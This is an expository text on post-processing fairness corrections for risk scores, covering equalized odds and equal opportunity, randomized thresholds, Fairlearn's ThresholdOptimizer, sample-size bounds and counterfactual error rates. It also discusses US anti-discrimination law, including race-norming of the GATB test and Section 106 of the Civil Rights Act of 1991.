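Equal opportunity and equalized odds lead to different results because the score is more accurate for white borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender approves the same share of repayers in every group. Among white applicants, it can reach that share while approving relatively few defaulters, and it keeps the resulting profit. Under equalized odds, it must also approve white defaulters as often as defaulters in the group for which the score works worst, so every group ends up on the lowest curve. On a lower curve, each extra repayer comes with more defaulters, so it is more profitable to lend less overall, and repayers of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

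Hardt and colleagues see this cost as a useful incentive. A lender that maximizes profit may refuse most members of a small group rather than learn how to assess them. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions about that group reduce the lender's profit in proportion to the group's size. The incentive is much stronger under equalized odds, because even a tiny group with a low ROC curve limits every other group to that curve. But the argument works best when the lender builds its own model. A lender that buys its scores can't make them more accurate, so it bears the cost unless the seller improves them or it finds a better score or extra information itself.

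The profit figures are illustrations, not estimates of what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account as a loss because this broad measure shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly.

### Allowing a small gap

A lender that finds exact equality too expensive can settle for approximate equality. Cruz and Hardt worked out how to find the best correction of this kind, for an experiment with 11,000 models. They let each group have its own pair of rates, as long as no two groups *g* and *h* differ by more than an allowed gap r:

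|FPR(g) − FPR(h)| ≤ r

|TPR(g) − TPR(h)| ≤ r

Here FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. Each group's point must also lie inside its own hull. The cost formula stays the same, except that its two rates are now weighted averages over the groups. Each group's false positive rate is weighted by its share of all defaulters, and its true positive rate by its share of all repayers. Setting r = 0 gives strict equalized odds, and setting r = 1 removes the fairness condition.

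This optimization problem is a linear program. Any dataset contains a finite number of different scores, so a group's ROC curve has a finite number of points and its hull is a polygon. A point is inside the polygon if it is on the right side of every edge, and each edge gives one linear inequality. The limits on the gaps and the averages in the cost are also linear. Hardt and colleagues were working with smooth curves in 2016, so they described the score version as no longer a linear program. Cruz and Hardt published their solution as free software, noting that popular fairness packages offered only exact equality.

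In one plotted example, strict equalized odds puts every group but one below its own curve, and the lender must randomize its decisions to reach those points. With r = 0.05, every group's point moves up to the edge of its own hull, and the lender no longer needs to randomize.

For the third lender, allowing a gap of 0.05 is enough to avoid randomization. Strict equality required (0.2, 0.65) in both groups and a coin toss in group *b*. With the gap, the lender can use a fixed cutoff of 0.6 in group *b*, which gives (0.2, 0.7). The false positive rates are still equal, the true positive rates differ by exactly 0.05, and the lender makes more good loans. But if each group has 10,000 repayers, 500 more of them get loans in group *b* than in group *a*.

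Allowing a gap doesn't always remove the need to randomize. If group *b*'s curve were much further above group *a*'s, every fixed cutoff would break one of the two limits, and the lender would have to either allow a larger gap or randomize.

### The objection to chance

Under a randomized threshold, two people with the same score and group can get different decisions, and the lender can give the refused applicant no reason except bad luck. The same person could also apply twice and get different answers, a practical problem that *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) acknowledges while arguing for randomized rules. The technique is still in common use, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) calls it a standard tool and uses it to equalize error rates before adjusting the stakes of the decision.

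Small and colleagues examined how chance affects individuals. They computed their own equalized odds solution for the credit data in the FICO study, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Refused below | Chance of approval in between | Approved from |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| Black | 23.5 | 97.2% | 85 |
| Asian | 35.5 | 72.8% | 49 |
| Hispanic | 30 | none | 30 |

Hispanic applicants' decisions need no randomization because their curve is the lowest at the chosen point, and a fixed cutoff puts them exactly there. The other three groups' curves lie above that point, so some of their decisions must be randomized to reach it.

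A white applicant who scores 25 has the same 50% chance of a loan as one who scores 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. One who scores 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant who scores 25. Small and colleagues also object that some chances exist only for one race, since no white applicant gets a 97.2% chance and no black applicant gets a 50% chance. This objection seems the weakest, because a 97.2% chance is better for black applicants than a 50% one. But the 97.2% chance applies to black applicants with scores from 23.5 to 85, so one who scores 80 still has a 2.8% chance of being denied a loan, and that denial serves only to make the group's error rates worse.

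Their remedy is to make the chance of approval rise steadily with the score. In the simplest version, a white applicant's chance is zero at a score of 9.5, rises in a straight line to about 35% at 37, and then rises more steeply to 100% at 52. Under this rule, an applicant who scores 49.5 has a chance of about 89%, and one who scores 25 has a chance of about 19%. Accuracy changes by no more than 0.016 percentage points, and the error rates remain almost exactly equal across groups. This is expected because two rules that give a group the same pair of rates make the same number of each kind of mistake.

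Making the chance of approval rise steadily with the score removes the jumps at the cutoffs and rewards people for improving their scores. It doesn't answer the original objection, because one in nine white applicants who score 49.5 is still refused while the other eight are approved. The range of scores in which luck matters also widens for white applicants, from 25–50 to 9.5–52, although it narrows for black applicants.

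Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, add that randomizing throws away information the lender already has and may leave no group better off, as with the second lender's correction. They prefer to improve predictions for the worse-predicted group by collecting more information about its members. On a Mexican survey of 70,305 households, they equalized both error rates in poverty predictions this way, without randomizing. Hardt and colleagues largely agree, recommending their correction only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. But a lender that buys finished scores has no model that can use additional features.

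That lender can avoid random decisions by allowing a small gap or by choosing equal opportunity. Neither guarantees the same decision for everyone with the same score. With the equal opportunity cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.63, an applicant who scores 0.61 gets a loan in group *a* but is refused in group *b*. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) shows that demographic parity has the same consequence. If a model's predictions differ between groups, any correction that makes them independent of group has to depend on group, so some people with identical predictions get different results. Fixed cutoffs still make the decision predictable, and the lender can tell a refused applicant what score would have been enough.

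### The defence of lotteries

Some philosophers think a lottery can be fairer than a fixed rule. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the work of John Broome, who holds that a person has a *claim* to a good when fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser at least a chance, which Broome regards as the next best thing to the kidney. If one claim is only slightly stronger, it would be odd for the other patient's chance to drop from a half to nothing, so Broome proposes weighting the lottery by the strength of the claims.

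The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery could be terribly unfair when claims are very unequal. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, the second might still win it. Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to people near the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, assuming that a quarter of them could join a support programme meant for people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. The 12.5% with the highest predicted need got places automatically, and the next 25% entered a weighted lottery for the remaining places. Compared with taking the top quarter, the lottery reduced the share of places going to people who did stay unemployed that long by only 0.8%.

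Like a randomized threshold, this approves everyone at the top, refuses everyone at the bottom and uses a lottery in the middle. Jain and colleagues also give a reason for randomizing that applies well to credit. When many organisations rely on the same score, a person just below the usual cutoff gets refused by all of them. If three lenders each toss a fair coin for that person instead, the chance of three refusals is only one in eight. A score is also an estimate, so a fixed cutoff separates people whom the lender can't reliably tell apart.

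The rest of the defence fits less well. Broome's lottery gives better odds to people with stronger claims, whereas a randomized threshold gives everyone between the two cutoffs the same odds. (The rising chances that Small and colleagues propose would satisfy Broome on this point.) The reasons for randomizing also differ. Jain and colleagues randomize because people near the cutoff have similar claims, but equalized odds requires randomizing wherever one group's curve lies above another's, and the amount of randomization depends on the distance between the curves. In the credit data, decisions about Hispanic applicants aren't randomized, even though those near the cutoff are just as hard to tell apart as anyone else.

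Jain and colleagues also restrict their argument to scarce goods, for which people's claims compete. Kidneys and places in a training programme are clear examples. Loans are less clear, because a lender with enough capital can approve everyone it expects to repay. The argument does not cover risk scores in criminal courts, where Jain and colleagues say it would be unfair to randomize because a court has to judge each defendant separately and not in comparison with others. Yet the equalized odds correction that Small and colleagues computed for COMPAS used a random draw to give white men with scores from 24 to 41 an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label.

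## What must be known when the correction is fitted and when it runs

The third lender's rule for group *b* consists of two cutoffs and the chance of approval between them. To set these numbers, the lender had to know how often people in each group repaid at each score, but it needs only a new applicant's score and group to apply them.

| | Fitting the correction | Deciding about a new person |
|---|---|---|
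| Score (R) | How many people in each group have each score | This person's score |
| Sensitive attribute (A) | The size of each group | This person's group |
| Outcome (Y) | The share who repay at each score, by group | Nothing |
| Chance | Nothing | One random number |
| Features, model weights, training data | Nothing | Nothing |

When fitting, the lender also has to choose a fairness condition and put a cost on each kind of mistake.

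Everything in the fitting column is a total or a share, so a table of totals can replace individual records. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, the table has eight counts. Hardt and colleagues used only such summaries in the FICO study. They note that one could also fit the correction under *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the totals so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. A credit bureau that holds data on race could therefore publish the totals, and a lender without such data could use them to compute its cutoffs.

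The runtime requirement is harder to avoid. The lender must know every applicant's group when it makes a decision, even though the law may restrict the use of this information and the lender may only be able to estimate it.

### One applicant at runtime

Suppose someone in group *b* applies to the third lender.

1. The lender buys the applicant's score, which is 0.61.
2. It records the applicant's group, *b*.
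3. It looks up group *b*'s cutoffs, 0.5 and 0.7, and the chance of approval between them, 0.5.
4. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1. Because 0.61 lies between the cutoffs, it approves the applicant if u is below 0.5. Here u is 0.83, so it refuses.
5. It stores u with the applicant's identity and the version of the rule.

Without the last step, the applicant could try again, and three applications with fresh draws would give a 7/8 chance of at least one approval. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, give the example of a randomized spam filter, which a spammer can beat by sending hundreds of copies of the same message.

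Storing u is better than storing the decision. An applicant with u = 0.83 in effect has a personal cutoff of 0.7, while one with u = 0.2 has a cutoff of 0.5. If the first applicant returns with a score of 0.61, the lender refuses again, but if the score has risen to 0.72, the lender approves. Because scores can change, the lender should draw a number for everybody, including people whose current scores make it irrelevant.

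Instead of storing u, the lender can compute it with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If the lender hashes a secret key together with the applicant's customer number, every repeat application gets the same u. Cotter and colleagues proved that hashing keeps group rates close to those of the randomized rule when the data covers many people and no one person makes up much of it. On law school data, replacing the random draw with a hash changed their performance measure by 0.001 on new records, while rounding each probability to yes or no changed it by 0.099.

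The hashed text has to be stable. Cotter and colleagues warn that a spammer could defeat a hashed filter by changing the spaces in a message. Likewise, if the lender hashed the whole application, an applicant could get a new draw by changing the stated income by a dollar.

A refused applicant might still suspect that the lender picked u to suit itself. *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (Boing Boing, 2012) describes a way to rule this out for airport searches. Each morning the security agency commits to a secret number, then rolls dice in public and adds the two to make the day's key. The key and a traveller's name determine whether the agency searches that traveller. In the evening the agency reveals the secret number, and anyone can check the day's selections. A lender could do the same, but it would need a new key after each reveal, so it would have to keep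 the old draws for people who apply again.

### How ThresholdOptimizer stores and runs the rule

Fairlearn, a free software package for measuring and reducing unfairness in models, includes a version of the method called ThresholdOptimizer. The user guide applies ThresholdOptimizer to a model that predicts hospital readmission from the records of diabetes patients. To equalize true positive rates for men and women, the stored rule for women uses cutoffs of 0.096 and 0.110, with a 37% chance of a "yes" between them. For men, the cutoffs are 0.099 and 0.104, with a 0.2% chance of a "yes" between them.

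For equalized odds, the software uses chance differently from Hardt and colleagues. It first finds the point on each group's own ROC curve with the chosen false positive rate. If that point is too high, it pulls the group down towards the diagonal by ignoring the score for a random share of people and deciding about them with a biased coin. For the third lender, the target was (0.2, 0.65), and group *b* could reach (0.2, 0.7) with a cutoff of 0.6. ThresholdOptimizer would ignore the score for 10% of group *b* and approve a fifth of them:

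true positive rate = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

The false positive rate stays at 0.2, but an applicant with a perfect score now has an 8% chance of refusal, and one with the worst possible score has a 2% chance of a loan. Under the two-cutoff rule, neither applicant's outcome depended on chance.

In Fairlearn's hospital example, with race as the sensitive attribute, the rule has a 44.5% chance of ignoring an Asian patient's score. When it does, it predicts readmission with probability 51.1%. Even the Asian patient with the lowest score therefore has about a 23% chance of being predicted to be readmitted. Fairlearn warns that such a chance is unacceptable in some applications.

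Someone using Fairlearn to correct a finished model has to set the `prefit` option, because by default the software retrains the model before fitting the thresholds. Before version 0.10, it also used a classifier's yes-or-no predictions by default instead of its scores, which loses the advantage of having a score. Since version 0.13, users can allow a small gap between groups, but not for equalized odds. The function that makes decisions takes the features as input because it passes them to the model to get a score. A lender that has only the score can supply it as the single feature, with a stand-in model that returns it unchanged.

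The random draw is the easiest part to get wrong. Unless the user supplies a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, the same data can produce different decisions each time, according to Fairlearn's *Mitigation* page. Even with a seed, a person's draw still depends on their place in the sequence, so if the lender decides about applicants one at a time with the same seed each time, everyone gets the same u. Everyone in group *b* then faces the same cutoff, and the group's error rates no longer match group *a*'s.

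### How many records are enough

Hardt and colleagues treated the joint distribution of R, A and Y as known. A lender has only a sample of it, and no finite sample can establish that two groups have exactly equal error rates. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. If a sample has two repayers in one group and three in the other, a fixed rule can approve none, half or all of the first group's repayers, and none, a third, two thirds or all of the second's. The rates match only if it approves all five or none. Fairlearn says ThresholdOptimizer is built to satisfy the chosen condition exactly, but it can do so only on the data used to fit it.

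Woodworth and colleagues (Srebro is one of them) therefore looked for gaps of a certain size, α. Their test measures the gap between two groups in true positive rates and in false positive rates, takes the larger, and raises an alarm if it exceeds α/2. They proved that with probability of at least 1 − δ, the test passes a rule that has no gap in the population and catches one with a gap of α or more, if the number of records n satisfies

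n > 16·ln(32/δ) / (α²·p)

Here p is the smallest share of records in any combination of group and outcome, such as defaulters in group *b*. To detect a gap of 10 percentage points (α = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) when the smallest cell holds 5% of the records (p = 0.05), the formula gives

16 × 6.46 / (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 207,000 records

This number is sufficient but very conservative, because the proof has to cover every possible case. Based on ordinary standard errors, about 20,000 records would probably be enough here, since the smallest cell would then have 1,000 people and the measured gap would rarely be off by more than 5 points.

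The formula is more useful for showing what drives the required sample size. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it by only a quarter, to about 258,000. Halving the gap from 10 points to 5 quadruples it, to about 827,000, and halving the smallest cell's share doubles it. A lender with a million customers may still have too little data if very few of them are defaulters from a small minority.

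The bound applies to checking a rule that already exists. The lender needs a separate set of records for the check, because a gap looks smaller on the data used to fit the rule, as it did in Putzel and Lee's tests.

### Outcomes that decisions hide or change

Fitting the correction to the log of a tool already in service can give misleading results, however large the log is. Such a log is the obvious source of data because it lists everyone's score, group, decision and outcome.

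Some outcomes are never observed. In the table of 200 invented applicants at the start, the lender approved 34 people in group *b*, of whom 30 repaid and 4 defaulted. It refused the other 66 and never learned whether they would have repaid. Because everyone with a known outcome was approved, the true and false positive rates computed from the log are both 100%, when they are really 50% and 10%. The same happens in group *a*, so the tool appears to satisfy equalized odds.

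The FICO study partly avoided this problem by counting defaults on any account, so someone refused by one lender could still have a recorded outcome with another. People with no credit from any lender had no recorded outcome.

Decisions can also change the outcomes that do appear in the log. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives the example of a hypothetical school district that assigns tutors to pupils at risk of failing. If a pupil passes only because of the tutor, the log shows a pass, just as it would for a pupil who needed no help.

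In their example, 60% of minority pupils who would fail without a tutor already get one, compared with 40% of majority pupils. The district adopts a tool that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes. In both groups, it flags 80% of pupils who fail and 10% of those who pass. Suppose tutoring enables half of the pupils who need it to pass.

| Per 100 pupils who would fail without a tutor | Minority | Majority |
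|---|---|---|
| Had a tutor | 60 | 40 |
| Passed because of the tutor | 30 | 20 |
| Failed | 70 | 80 |
| Flagged among those who failed (80%) | 56 | 64 |
| Flagged among those who passed (10%) | 3 | 2 |
| Flagged in total | 59 | 66 |

The tool finds 66% of majority pupils in need but only 59% of minority pupils, although its recorded error rates are equal. The better the tutoring works, the wider this gap becomes. If a tutor always prevents failure, the figures are 52% and 38%. A district that then gave tutors only to flagged pupils would cut the share of minority pupils in need who get one from 60% to 38%. (The example assumes that the tool's flags depend only on group and recorded outcome, which would be roughly true of a tool that predicts recorded outcomes very well.)

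### Counterfactual equalized odds

Mishler and colleagues respond by replacing Y with Y⁰, the outcome a person would have without any intervention, and requiring equal error rates with respect to Y⁰. They call this *counterfactual equalized odds*. The correction is still a linear program in the same four probabilities, with an allowed gap for each of the two error rates.

The difficulty is that nobody observes Y⁰ for people who did get the intervention. Mishler and colleagues estimate it with two models. The first predicts μ, the chance that a person has the bad outcome without the intervention, and learns this from people who did not get it. The second predicts π, the chance that the person gets the intervention. For someone who got it, the method uses μ in place of the missing outcome. For someone who did not, it uses

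μ + (Y − μ) / (1 − π)

Suppose an untutored pupil had a predicted risk of failure of 0.3 and a 50% chance of getting a tutor. The formula gives 1.7 if the pupil fails and −0.3 if the pupil passes. Neither value is a valid probability, but if 30% of such pupils fail, the average is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0.3, which is. Dividing by 1 − π gives more weight to untutored pupils of a kind that usually gets a tutor, because few such pupils go untutored.

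This is called a *doubly robust* estimate. Its error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it can be accurate even when each model is only moderately good.

The lender or school now needs more data to fit the correction, namely individual records that include past decisions and enough background information to explain them. That information need not match the features the original tool used. At runtime, the correction still needs only the existing prediction and the person's group. Mishler and colleagues see this as an advantage over training a new model, because the background data are needed only for the fitting, not for each new person.

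The method also relies on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Among people with the same recorded background, group and prediction, treatment must have been assigned as if at random. Every kind of person must also have had some chance of going untreated.

That last assumption is a problem for lenders. The outcome of interest is what happens if the lender approves the loan, so every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. A lender with a strict cutoff of 620 has never approved anyone at 600, so it cannot tell from its data whether a cutoff of 580 would be right. It could approve a small random share of people below the cutoff to find out. A lender that uses a randomized threshold already collects such data, at least for scores between its two cutoffs.

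Mishler and colleagues tried the method on 5,278 COMPAS records, treating scores of 5 and above as "high risk". The intervention was detention, and they counted anyone who left jail within three days as released. They allowed a gap of 5 percentage points. The correction changed 9% of black defendants' "high risk" labels to "low risk" and 23% of white defendants' "low risk" labels to "high risk".

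| | Black, before → after | White, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk among those who would not reoffend if released | 43% → 39% | 24% → 42% |
| Labelled low risk among those who would reoffend if released | 30% → 36% | 53% → 41% |

Total errors rose from 36% to 39%. The correction narrowed the two gaps mostly by labelling more white defendants high risk, including many who would not have reoffended. After the correction, the 95% confidence intervals for the gaps reached 12 and 10 points, so half of the 5,278 records were too few to confirm that the gaps were within 5 points. Mishler and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration because they had only age, sex, prior crimes and the severity of the charge to explain who was released.

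In a test on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the correction labelled practically every call low risk when a false alarm counted more than 1.5 times as much as a missed case. It labelled every call high risk when a missed case counted more than twice as much as a false alarm. Between those ratios, it hardly changed the original predictions. Whoever fits the correction should therefore probably try a range of relative weights for the two errors, since a modest change in this ratio can make the tool useless.

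### ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied ThresholdOptimizer to predictions about crime, income, bar exams, consumer and farm loans, health care and school results. Two of its eight evaluations used the same law school data. Each evaluation included two or three types of model, making 21 combinations of model and evaluation.

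The main measure was the gap in selection rates, the difference between the highest and lowest shares predicted 1 in any group. With demographic parity as the condition, this gap shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it had started above 0.2 (6 of 11 or 7 of 12 if the law school data count only once). It grew in 3 of the 4 cases where it had started below 0.05. With equalized odds as the condition, the gap in error rates shrank in 15 of the 21 combinations.

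The correction appeared to fail in over a third of the cases that needed it most, but Narla's own checks show that most of these failures came from how the study measured and fitted it.

Tiny groups caused four of the five cases. The COMPAS test records included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the income data had a group of five people. In a group of seven, one changed decision moves the selection rate by 14 percentage points. Narla repeated the calculation using only groups with at least 30 test records, which kept more than 99% of the people.

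| Data and model | Gap, all groups | Gap, groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Income, random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
| Income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

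The gap of 0.714 that appears twice is exactly five sevenths. With the smallest groups left out, the correction narrowed the gap in all six cases, and the overall count rose from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. The seven Asian defendants are too few to tell whether the correction was fair to them.

The remaining failure came from fitting the thresholds on the records that had trained the model, as Fairlearn's examples do. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can nearly memorise its training records. On the school data it predicted all of them correctly. Its scores are much more extreme on those records than on new people, so thresholds fitted to the training records don't suit new people. The gap on new records rose from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla set aside a quarter of the training records and fitted the thresholds on those, the gap fell to 0.007. Logistic regression and gradient boosting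 memorise less, and using separate records improved their results somewhat less. A lender that buys its scores has an advantage, because the seller probably didn't train the model on that lender's recent customers.

An unset seed initially affected every result. Narla had fixed the seeds of the underlying models, but ThresholdOptimizer draws its own random numbers when it makes decisions, so identical runs gave different results. Supplying a seed in all 22 places where the code obtained decisions made the results repeatable, but each figure still reflects a single set of draws, so the results are no more representative than before. Fairlearn exposes the probabilities behind the decisions, and averaging them would remove the randomness of the draws.

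The three cases where the correction widened a small gap are weak evidence that it harms models that are already fair. All four near-fair cases came from the two loan datasets, and in one of the three the gap only went from 0.018 to 0.019. Narla also changed the objective when adding the fairness condition. The original models used a standard cutoff, while the corrected ones used cutoffs chosen for *balanced accuracy*, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight however rare defaulters are. On the farm loans, gradient boosting predicted default for about 2% of borrowers before the correction and 16 to 19% after it. A model that flags only 2% of people can hardly have a large gap between groups, so the gap's rise from 0.009 to 0.031 may have more to do with the new objective than with the fairness condition. Narla acknowledges not having run the comparison needed to separate the two effects.

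The same change explains an apparent success on consumer loans. Gradient boosting had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The correction brought this ratio to almost 1 by raising the share flagged from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

### When the fitted rule goes out of date

A fitted rule stays correct only while scores keep the same relation to groups and outcomes. If the seller rescales its score, a cutoff of 0.63 no longer selects the same people. If a recession makes more people default but scores keep their distribution among repayers and among defaulters within each group, the groups' error rates stay equal. The rule then still meets the chosen fairness condition, though it may no longer minimize expected loss.

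Narla proposed watching for such changes with a *cumulative sum* monitor. At each step, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap in selection rates exceeds 0.11 to a running total, and it raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 per step and sets off the alarm at the third step. This improves on checking each period separately because small excesses add up.

Narla tested this monitor in a simulation. For each of the 21 combinations, the gap drifted steadily from its corrected value 60% of the way back to its original value. The monitor flagged nine combinations within two steps of deployment because the correction had not brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of drift and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay high long enough to trigger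 a flag.

The simulation shows that the monitor can detect a drift of a known size, and roughly how long detection takes. It can't show how often real tools drift, how fast, or in which fields, because Narla set the size of every drift in advance and observed no tool in use.

The monitor also tracked selection rates, which a lender knows as soon as it makes its decisions. Equalized odds and equal opportunity depend on outcomes, which a lender would have to wait 18 to 24 months to observe under the FICO study's definition of default. By then the seller may have replaced the score.

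## Whether the law allows the sensitive attribute in a decision

A lender with cutoffs of 620 for group *a* and 580 for group *b* refuses an applicant from group *a* who scores 600 and approves one from group *b* with the same score. If the groups are races, United States law generally forbids this in lending and explicitly forbids the equivalent in hiring. The law is less strict about using race to check a model for unfairness, so a lender may be able to fit a correction but not legally use it to make decisions.

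### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

Both theories apply to employment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court recognised the second in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), holding that Title VII also covers practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" (quoted in the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*).

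The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) sets out the rules for proving disparate impact. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. Business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

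A derived predictor reduces disparate impact through disparate treatment. Under a single cutoff of 620, the first lender approved 65% of group *a* and 34% of group *b*. Lowering group *b*'s cutoff to 580 raises its approval rate to 57%, so the gap shrinks from 31 points to 8. This change weakens any disparate impact claim from group *b* but gives an applicant from group *a* who scores 600 a new claim of disparate treatment.

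Disparate impact cases usually compare selection rates, while equal opportunity compares true positive rates. A lender that meets equal opportunity can therefore still face a disparate impact claim, as the remaining 8-point gap suggests.

### Test scores converted by race

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, faced this conflict decades before machine learning made it common. State employment offices used its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to choose which job seekers to refer to employers. According to Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the service had concluded by 1980 that the test could predict performance in almost any job. But black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. The service feared that employers would avoid the test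 because of its disparate impact.

Its solution was *within-group scoring*. An office converted each applicant's raw scores into scores for five families of jobs, then into percentiles within the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other). For one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. The office referred people in order of these percentiles and did not tell employers which group an applicant belonged to.

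The service gave state offices the new system in 1981, according to Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile magazine article. The article describes an applicant who took the test in Virginia in December 1989. According to his handout, a score of 50 meant he had done better than 49% of people nationwide, but the score compared him only with his own group.

The percentile conversion used only a person's score and group, so selecting people above a percentile cutoff was a derived predictor. It was meant to achieve demographic parity and required no data on job performance.

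In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the Justice Department's head of civil rights, objected in a letter that the conversion was unconstitutional and violated Title VII. He argued that the law allowed racial preferences only as a last resort against persistent discrimination by a specific employer. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law disagreed, pointing out that an appeals court had approved adding 250 points to minority candidates' scores on a promotion exam. The case law was inconsistent, and in 1987 another appeals court rejected a fire department's plan to choose from lists ranked separately by race and sex.

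The Employment Service agreed in 1986 to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, had examined it.

### Equal chances for able workers

The committee reported in 1989. Its chapter on scoring, the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, includes a study of 136 carpenters who were already employed. Their supervisors rated their work, and the researchers split both the ratings and the test scores at arbitrary cutoffs.

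| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed the test | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Good workers among those who passed | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

The first two rows give the true and false positive rates, and both are higher for white carpenters. A good black carpenter was much more likely to fail than a good white one. But the last row shows that black carpenters who passed were less likely to be good workers than white carpenters who passed, so an employer who looked only at that row would conclude that the test favoured black applicants.

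The committee distinguished fairness in prediction from fairness in selection among people who perform equally well. It noted that a test can satisfy both only if it predicts perfectly or if scores and performance have the same joint distribution in every group. This is essentially the conflict between calibration and equalized odds, 27 years before the dispute over COMPAS. (The carpenter study is too small to establish much by itself, and supervisors' ratings can be biased.)

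The committee recommended adjustments that would give able minority and majority applicants "approximately equal chances of referral", which is close to equal opportunity. It also worked out how large they should be. Let m be the gap between two groups' average test scores and r the correlation between scores and job performance, with both measured in standard deviations. If the test predicts equally well for both groups, their average performance differs by rm. That difference accounts for r × rm of the gap in scores, which leaves

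(1 − r²)m

between people who perform equally well. The committee proposed adding this amount to each minority applicant's score. With r at 0.3, its estimate for the GATB, the adjustment is 91% of the gap. This is almost the same as within-group scoring, which removes all of it. A better test would need a smaller adjustment.

The committee modeled offices that referred the top 20% of majority applicants, with r at 0.2 and a gap of 0.9 standard deviations. These offices would refer about 4% of minority applicants using raw scores, 20% using within-group scoring and 19% using the new adjustment. Either method of adjusting scores would lower their correlation with performance from 0.22 to 0.20. When the committee assumed that the test slightly overpredicted minority performance, within-group scoring lowered the correlation more, from 0.23 to 0.18.

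The committee also suggested referring everyone who qualified on either raw or adjusted scores. In its example, an employer with two vacancies asks for four applicants and gets six. Nobody loses a referral, but the employer still has only two jobs, so it faces the conflict when it hires. A lender could not avoid the conflict this way, because approving everyone who passes either cutoff amounts to using the lower cutoff for one group.

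The committee objected that the existing system deceived applicants by giving them percentiles without explaining the comparison group. It wanted offices to report the within-group percentile, name the group, and include an estimate of the applicant's chance of above-average performance. It took no position on whether within-group scoring was legal.

Gottfredson, an opponent of the practice, argued that the committee had presented a political choice as a scientific finding, and that treating all good workers as equally able hid differences in their performance. These are fair criticisms, since a correlation can't establish which errors matter most. Gottfredson also objected that the adjustment would mainly help high-scoring minority applicants, not the low scorers whom the test had wrongly rejected. This is only partly right, because lowering a fixed cutoff helps applicants just below it,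 not those who already pass, though good workers with very low scores still fail.

### Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The committee's idea of fairness appeared in the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. Gottfredson reports that publicity about this embarrassed the sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that their bill would lead to quotas. Members of both parties then supported a ban on adjusting scores.

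Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 took effect on 21 November 1991. When an employer or agency selects or refers people for jobs or promotions, the section forbids it to adjust test scores, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter test results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The section's wording directly describes what a derived predictor does. An employer that passed one race at 70 and another at 65 would be using different cutoffs, and one that reversed some predictions at random within a group would be altering results. The section has no exception for benign purposes. However, it does not cover age or disability, and it applies only to "employment related tests", which it does not define. A scored exam clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a model's rating of a CV does.

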